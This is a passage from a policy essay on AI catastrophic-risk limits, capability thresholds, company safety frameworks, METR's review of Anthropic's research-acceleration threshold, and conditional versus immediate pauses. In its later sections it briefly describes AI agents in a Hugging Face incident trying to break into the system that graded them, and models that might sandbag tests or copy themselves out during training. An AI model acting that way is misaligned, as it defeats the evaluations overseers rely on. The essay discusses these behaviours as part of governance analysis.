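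Expertise cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Differences that large come partly from values. American rules for oil and gas facilities, for example, set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, which reflects a judgement about whom to protect most. Even HSE's criterion for large accidents rested on a decision by ministers. A regulator's authority over AI would likewise have to come from elected politicians.

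A legislature has that authority, and it can weigh cures against the risk of extinction in a way that a safety regulator usually can't. But voters have given it little guidance. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues, so the 2026 elections fell far short of the informed choice that Häggström wants. The issue is also becoming more partisan, so a limit that one party sets may not last past the next election. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

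National legislatures also represent only a small share of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but human extinction would kill the other 96% too. An international body could in principle represent everyone, and many people like the idea. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts, "who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies, so less than a quarter of voters chose national governments. This is weaker evidence of support for a world regulator than it looks, because the international option combined very different institutions and only 1.5% of the experts invited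 took part. Many of the governments in such a body would also be unaccountable to their own citizens.

Public deliberation could supply some of the informed consent that elections and polls do not. A government might choose a few hundred people by lot, let them question experts for several weeks, and ask them to recommend a limit. There is some evidence that people's views change when they learn more. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after an hour-long Harvard event on AI risk, and the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and the only speaker was Soares, who thinks disaster almost certain. An assembly that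 heard mainly from one side could reflect the organisers' views more than the public's, so opposing experts would need equal time.

The best arrangement would probably have an elected legislature, advised by a citizens' assembly, decide which harms to limit and what probability to accept. A regulator would turn that decision into rules, the company would have to prove that it met them, and the regulator would check the evidence. Until there is an international agreement, the legislature should set a stricter limit than its own voters would accept for themselves, because people abroad would bear the same risk with no vote and less assurance of sharing the benefits.

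## Estimating the risk and turning a limit into capability thresholds

Once a legislature had chosen a risk limit, someone would still have to estimate the risk to tell whether a developer had met it. Published estimates of the danger from AI range from 5% or less to 90% or more, partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are answering different questions.

### What the experts' numbers refer to

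A risk limit applies to a particular harm over a particular period, so it can't be compared with a figure quoted alone, such as the 50% that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave in TIME in October 2026. The 10 to 20% that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave on BBC radio in December 2024 is easier to use because he meant human extinction within thirty years. Spread evenly over those thirty years, that is 0.35 to 0.74% a year, or 35 to 74 times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public. The median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline.

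Some estimates combine the chance that someone builds superintelligence with the chance that it then goes wrong. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, puts the first at about one in three within a year and thinks that AI systems would then probably take over. If "probably" means more than half, the combined chance is at least one in six. But a board deciding whether to launch needs the second figure, more than 50%, because it needs to know the risk if it goes ahead.

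### Building an estimate from survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk by listing the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

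Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. "Destruction" here means any of three outcomes over a few thousand years: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include AI systems holding political power while leaving people free in their personal lives.

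The table shows five sets of assumptions from the paper. The last column leaves out the two plateaus, so it gives the chance of destruction once extremely powerful AI exists.

| View | Chance of success: technical plateau, ban, alignment, oversight | Destruction overall | Destruction once the AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
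| Trusts alignment most | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% |

The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to launch. A moderate optimist could truthfully put the danger at about 6% and still accept a 25% risk by voting to launch.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the overall risk of AI destroying humanity is at least about 5%. To keep the risk from exceeding 5%, someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). They think such confidence is hard to justify, because each way humanity might survive has its own problem. For example, a ban needs the agreement of competing countries, and oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

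The method is good at showing where people disagree but less useful for settling their disagreements, because every input is still a guess. The optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold on each of the four chances of failure, which multiplies to a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the problem. Someone who enters 50% whenever they are unsure gets a 25% chance of destruction with two survival stories and 1.6% with six. The long period also makes the total hard to compare with an annual limit. A 5% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years is about 1 in 58,000 a year, which is within HSE's upper limit, but most of the danger would probably come in the first few decades.

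### Whether the numbers are measurements

Sceptics object that these figures only look like measurements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that a probability needs some basis, such as the frequency of similar past events or a well-tested theory. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a well-tested theory of when it would. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and they can't build up a record of accurate forecasts because the event can happen only once.

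Koessler and colleagues favour risk limits but concede that data on past incidents are scarce, that researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and that companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant knowledge.

The sceptics are right that a 10% estimate of extinction is less reliable than an engineer's estimate of how often a valve will fail. But the risk may still be large, and a limit can still be useful without good estimates. The precision a regulator needs depends on the limit. A regulator applying Bostrom's stopping risk of 9.8% would have to tell a 5% risk from a 20% one, which no current method can do. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year would only require it to recognise that no developer can show its risk is that low. With today's estimates, a very strict limit would therefore work as a ban, while a loose one would leave regulators and companies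 arguing about the estimate.

Smaller and more specific harms are easier to estimate. Analysts can break a biological attack into stages and test some of them, which they cannot do for the escape of a superintelligence.

### From a limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues' method for deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit has four steps, starting with the limit itself.

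Whoever sets the limit has to specify the harm, the period, where the harm counts and how directly the AI must cause it. A limit on one part of the risk should be stricter than a limit on the whole. US regulators, for example, used to cap the risk from each of three rocket-launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) at 30 in a million, and later replaced these caps with a single cap of 100 in a million for all three combined. A twelve-month period would suit a company's planning cycle but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

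The second step is to map the paths from a model's abilities to the harm. AI has too many uses for a complete map, so Koessler and colleagues would start with a few important scenarios. Even this would improve on common practice, since Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The third step is to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The last step is to choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit.

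Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that analysts estimate that a group of novices attempts such an attack once every two years on average, that without AI each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a weapon, and that a finished weapon has a 10% chance of killing that many people. The risk without AI is then 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000 a year.

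If a model raises the chance of producing a weapon to *s*, the risk it adds is

0.5 × (*s* − 0.001) × 0.1

This reaches 1 in 10,000 when *s* is 0.003. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to raise a novice group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer would need a substitute measure, such as how often novices complete harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help.

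Now suppose a new model would raise the chance to 2%. That would add a risk of 9.5 in 10,000 a year, which is 9.5 times the limit. The developer could therefore release the model only with safeguards that kept about 90% of such groups from getting help. Safeguards that stopped 95% would bring the added risk down to about half the limit. But if groups actually make five attempts a year, the added risk with the same model and safeguards would be almost five times the limit. The developer could not discover this error by testing the model, because the error is in the estimate of how many attempts terrorists make.

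In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. A company that ignores likelihood can set its thresholds too strictly if few people could misuse an ability, or too loosely if many are ready to misuse a modest one.

### Low estimates and advisory limits

A risk limit lets a company compare different dangers. A company with separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may be tolerating ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without knowing it. A limit also lets the company choose the cheapest safeguards that work. Koessler and colleagues admit that careful estimates could produce the same consistency without a limit, but a company can commission an estimate and then ignore it.

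Besides unreliable estimates, one objection to a risk limit is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and its makers can't answer for every consequence. One reply is that the rule can specify which effects count, for instance by including attacks that people carry out with a model but excluding job losses. Another objection is that setting a limit means putting a value on lives and on future generations, but companies already do this implicitly.

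The third objection, about incentives, is more serious. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding later that a high risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a new reason to make its risk estimate low. In the invented example, the unprotected model's estimated risk is 9.5 times the limit. Cutting each of the three factors in the formula by a little more than half would bring the estimate under the limit, and nobody could prove any of the lower figures wrong.

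Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having each judge only one stage of the attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it. An assessor who doesn't see the other stages finds it harder to steer the overall estimate. This should help, though the company could still influence the result by choosing the stages and assessors. Regulators may eventually have to make their own estimates, which would take considerable expertise.

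Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the developer might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator that could veto the launch. This is sensible while estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But a purely advisory limit lets a company explain away an inconvenient result, which the limit was supposed to prevent. The veto is therefore the most important part of the proposal, and it should belong to someone who does not profit from the launch.

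### What companies have promised and what the law requires

None of the main company policies and laws states an acceptable probability of catastrophe. However, the 16 companies at the Seoul summit agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the threshold they had chosen.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic intends to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of future safety work. It also intends to have its senior leaders and board approve big advances in capability. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it would like every company to be required to do.

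OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its rule for the Critical threshold is the clearest provision for a halt in the three companies' policies, because it covers development as well as release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. In the 2024 version, possible responses if the protections weren't ready included pausing release or development and testing more precisely.

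The European Union's AI Act calls for safety measures in proportion to the severity and probability of systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the model meets them. Every signatory must assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

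California requires large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their published safety frameworks. Its law defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing a bill that would have banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

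| Policy or law | What it treats as unacceptable | Whether it requires a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Severe risk above a threshold the company chose | Yes, if safeguards can't reduce the risk, but the promise is voluntary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Dangerous abilities without a strong argument that the risk is under control | No promise to stop alone |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical abilities without adequate safeguards | Release waits at High, development stops at Critical |
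| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Critical Capability Levels without matching protection | A hold is one option |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk that fails the company's own criteria | Yes, until the risk is acceptable |
| California and New York | No fixed limit | No |

The EU code comes closest to a legal rule on whether a company may proceed, but the company itself writes the criterion. In California, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of promising less by writing a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally.

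### Measuring risk against what already exists

Terrorists and cybercriminals were dangerous before AI, so a limit on the total risk of an attack would hold developers responsible for risk they didn't cause. For such dangers, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the marginal risk, which is the amount a model adds to the risk that already exists. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

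Choosing the baseline is difficult. It could be the world without AI, the world with competitors' models, or the world with the company's own earlier models as well. If the baseline rises with every release, the limit no longer caps the total risk. In the invented example, suppose every developer obeys the rule and each new model adds exactly the permitted 1 in 10,000 to the risk left by the one before. After ten releases, the yearly chance of an attack has risen from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 950.

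A moving baseline also lets one careless company lower the standard for all the others. If a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, a developer can claim that its unprotected model adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might even include in the baseline models they only expect competitors to release, so that each behaves recklessly because it thinks the others will. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to cover absolute risk even where the marginal risk is small.

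Looking at marginal risk makes sense to the extent that one model is a substitute for another. Models are roughly substitutes as sources of dangerous information, which an attacker needs only once. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, withholding a second such model saves very few lives and deprives people of its benefits. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each new superintelligence is another system that might escape. Two independent launches that each carry a 10% risk together carry a 19% risk, so the second company can't use the first launch to justify its own.

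A regulator could use both measures by capping the total risk from AI, measured from a fixed year, and setting a smaller limit for each model. If the total approached the cap, the regulator would have to tighten the rules for every developer, including those whose latest model added little risk. No single company could do this.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic reaches one of its thresholds when its AI speeds up AI research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. The danger is indirect, because each new model helps build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to check that it is safe.

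In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report's evidence about this threshold did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended larger surveys and evidence that would give earlier warning.

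In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because models were scoring too near the top of its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It reported in November that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain of its broader estimate that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz quotes it as saying that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with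 help from AI*.

Much of the evidence came from three models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who looked only at public models could still have argued that, apart from a single jump, the pace had not changed. A company that checked its threshold only at release would therefore have missed much of the change.

Staff reported much larger gains than the benchmarks showed. Those using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet the company's overall progress had only doubled. Some of that gap could be real, since writing code faster doesn't make experiments finish faster. But the gap still suggests that a survey is a poor way to find out whether a company has passed a threshold.

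The philosopher Toby Ord challenged the benchmark result because Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, he put the acceleration at only about 1.4 times. Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main part. METR also tried different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly always found an acceleration of about two times. Ord's objection is still a good one against the public evidence, but outsiders can't judge how much the redacted evidence weakens it.

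### Whether Anthropic had passed the threshold

Anthropic said in its August report that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The statement was correct by a margin of 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. According to AP, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company has since agreed with this conclusion in its latest filing for a stock market listing, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

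The dispute was possible partly because Anthropic had not settled how certain it needed to be. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the data can't show whether the true figure is above or below it. The safeguards were already due in October if they are required as soon as the company can no longer rule out a doubling, but they may not be due yet if it must first be confident of one. Koessler and colleagues treat the choice between false alarms and missed dangers as a value judgement, so a company or regulator should make it before the results arrive.

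The baseline for the comparison was also ambiguous. Making two years of progress in one means moving at twice the historical pace, but the August statement, as Benzinga reported it, compared the pace with what it would have been without AI. The two baselines can give different answers. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast, even though it now makes two years of progress in one.

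Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the details might increase the danger that the threshold is meant to control. A regulator with confidential access could check the evidence without making it public, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

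### Changing a threshold as a model approaches it

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, because the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then it had dropped the promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

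The 2026 revision was a bigger change. Calvin mainly objects that it abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals do, if the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei responded by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety or on principle, including delaying Mythos and filtering aggressively for biological dangers. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive. They are good evidence that the company cares about safety, but they don't replace a rule that outsiders can hold it to.

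Companies need to revise their thresholds. The first ones were written before anyone had much experience of testing advanced AI models, and Koessler and colleagues warn against locking in safety measures too early. But a company that loosens a threshold when its newest model is about to cross it loses the main benefit of setting one in advance. One remedy would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the company announces it, while stricter thresholds take effect at once. California's law requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but still allows it to loosen a threshold that its latest model has just passed.

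## Conditional and unconditional pauses compared

A capability threshold has most force when crossing it starts a conditional pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early design for AI companies, proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some research and development, and other developers who learn of the result pause related work. They would resume only after putting precautions in place and reaching certain safety thresholds. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would repeat the process at a series of thresholds. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

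The three main alternatives to a conditional pause are an immediate pause, a permanent ban, and release followed by correction. In the last of these, which is how most software reaches the public, developers release each new model, watch for harm, and then repair or withdraw it.

| Policy | What starts the halt | What ends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and correct | Harm that has already happened | A repair | The first serious harm may be irreversible |
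| Conditional pause | A model reaching a stated trigger | A stated safety condition | The tests may miss the danger |
| Immediate pause | The decision to pause | A date or a new agreement | It may come before there is much to study |
| Permanent ban | The decision to ban | Nothing | People never get the benefits |

### The 2023 letter, the 2025 statement and the proposed ban

The best-known call for an immediate pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. It asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter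 Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not cover other AI research or products already on the market. The letter did not make the new safety rules a condition for ending the pause, so a company could have resumed training after six months even if the rules were unfinished.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

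In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that replaced the six-month limit with two conditions. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. The first signatories included both Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and more than 134,000 people have now signed. Stuart Russell, another signatory, says in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures.

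Russell is right about the form of the proposal, which resembles the rule that a company must show a reactor is safe before running it. But if scientists never reach a consensus, the prohibition is permanent. The statement also doesn't specify when work on superintelligence begins, so a company training a slightly stronger model could claim that it wasn't doing such work.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much stricter regime that would apply at once. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on their book's website, they propose making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a leading AI chip of 2024, and banning research as well. They argue that setting the limit too high would kill everyone, which is far worse than hampering a few people's projects by setting it too low. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute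 where both men work, outlines a draft international agreement that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took.

MIRI presents the agreement as a way to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence and to gain time for research on safe designs, so it is closer to an indefinite pause than to a permanent ban. The summary describes how the parties could amend the rules, but it doesn't name a condition that would end the prohibition.

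More recent proposals mix these forms. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) reports that in October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years while people kept using existing ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for a trigger. Governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and American developers would resume, as slowly as they safely could, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

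### The case for waiting for a trigger

A 2023 essay written for an online debate urged people worried about AI to aim for conditional pauses rather than unconditional ones. One trigger it suggested was the ability to replicate autonomously, meaning that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer would have to stop once its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. This threshold leaves some margin, because even a model that could do all of ten necessary steps, each with 80% reliability, would complete the whole sequence in only about one attempt in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

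The essay's case against pausing immediately rests mainly on four claims:

1. A month of pause produces more safety research if researchers have stronger models to study.
2. Clearer evidence of danger makes people willing to pause for longer.
3. Using stronger models teaches people how to handle them.
4. A condition tied to harm wins wider support than a halt that begins now.

The claim about research has held up well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment with studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Amodei has an interest in thinking that his company was right not to stop in 2023, but the attack on Hugging Face supports him, because researchers could not have studied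 that behaviour in models that were incapable of it.

The chance to learn more from stronger models is now a weaker reason to delay a pause. If current models already offer more lessons than researchers can absorb, a stronger model would add danger without making a pause much more useful. If stronger models always did make a pause more useful, the best time for one would be just before launch, which is where Bostrom's models place it. Amodei believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which is a reason to start earlier.

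Evidence of danger has made companies more willing to pause, though not yet for long. OpenAI halted some of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic delayed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates from a model that this delay, during which other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Governments have been even less willing to act, and Nautilus reports that both the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

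The Hugging Face incident also seems to have persuaded more people than years of testing did. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would lead other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that this mostly had not happened, because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high.

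Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, calls this the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 and still had no compelling evidence of high risk nine months later. A government that waits until the danger is clear to everyone would have to let developers continue throughout that zone.

Companies have learned a good deal about misuse from running stronger models. To keep its models from helping with biological weapons, Anthropic had to build filters, deal with false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partners who offered the models on other platforms applied the same rules. But some of this learning is slower than AI progress. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of biological risk and found that more powerful models are available by the time such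 studies finish. This is an argument for a pause to let the research catch up.

Polls broadly support the claim about popularity. In September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an earlier poll reported by Hardin, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the Future of Life Institute, which released the poll, campaigns for this policy.

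Conditional rules have also made more progress with companies and regulators than immediate pauses have. The companies at the Seoul summit accepted one in principle, and the EU code of practice contains another. But part of the appeal is that a conditional rule requires almost nothing of a company until a model meets the condition. The essay lists as an advantage that nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. A company's support for such a rule is therefore poor evidence that it will stop once the condition is met.

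The author thought a permanent ban might be the best outcome of all, but set it aside as unrealistic. A world able to enforce one could probably solve many of its other problems too, and could develop many of AI's benefits more slowly by other means. Such a ban is still a long way off, although in November 2026 U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

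### How a promise about safeguards becomes a pause

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example concerns a model that can act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

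The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The second safeguard is necessary because anyone who stole the weights could undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

A developer may not release or even store the model until it can provide both safeguards. Karnofsky expects the developer to pause once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near, because there is little point in training a model it would have to delete. A developer that expects to reach the tripwire in 12 months and have the safeguards ready in 18 would have to pause for about six months. If it spent more on security and had the safeguards ready in 12 months, it would not have to pause.

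A promise to pause conditionally gives a company a reason to start work on its safeguards early. It is also easier for sceptics to accept, because if they are right that the danger is remote, the company will pay for little more than the tests.

For the same reason, Anthropic's promise later became very hard to keep. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the safeguards at that level to include protecting the model weights from theft by governments. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the strongest security of this kind as "currently not possible". Keeping the promise might have meant pausing for years while rivals continued, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped it.

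In his primer, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would free a company from its promise if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building more capable models. He also expected that regulation would eventually have to back up voluntary promises. By 2026 he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

OpenAI's two-week halt in August is partial evidence against this prediction, because a capability threshold helped to trigger it, though Karnofsky might not consider so short a halt significant. According to A News, OpenAI has also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

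### Late detection and better algorithms

A conditional pause fails if the danger arrives before the test detects it. A model might copy itself to outside computers during training, or deliberately do badly on its tests. According to the 2023 essay, both are so difficult that a model would almost certainly pass most tests of self-replication before it could do either. The essay also suggested having several auditors examine each model and paying them according to how much ability they could draw out of it, so that they would profit from exposing a model that was hiding what it could do.

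The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to break into the system that graded their performance, so harm can begin during testing. But models capable of that attack would very probably have passed the early tests the author had in mind. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against setting triggers late than against conditional pauses in general.

How reliable the trigger has to be depends on how much more a later pause would achieve. Suppose that an immediate pause removes a share *a* of the risk, and that a later pause of the same length removes a larger share *c*. Let *m* be the chance that the danger arrives before the trigger, so that the later pause achieves nothing. The later pause is better if

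*c* × (1 − *m*) > *a*, or *m* < 1 − *a*/*c*

If an immediate pause would remove 20% of the risk and a later one 50%, waiting is better unless the trigger for the later pause fails more than 60% of the time. If the immediate pause would remove 40% instead, the trigger may fail no more than 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why waiting was easier to defend in 2023. As researchers learn more from current models, the amount of risk an immediate pause would remove gets closer to the amount a later one would, so the trigger has to be more reliable.

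In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development. An immediate pause can start with only the ability to restrain development, while a conditional pause also needs the ability to evaluate risk. This gives an immediate pause an advantage while tests remain as ambiguous as Anthropic found them.

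Better algorithms are a problem for both kinds of pause because they could make existing systems unacceptably risky while new training is on hold. The 2023 essay assumed that the resources needed to cause a global catastrophe would fall by about a factor of three (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, a dangerous system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in four years. MIRI's draft therefore restricts algorithm research as well as training.

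The essay proposes continuing to test the strongest models throughout a pause, tightening the controls as algorithms improve, and withdrawing any released model that users have pushed over a threshold. Developers could not publish the weights of such models, since nobody can recall published weights. These measures would also help an immediate pause, but a later pause would begin with stronger models and more chips, so a smaller improvement in algorithms would be enough to cross a threshold.

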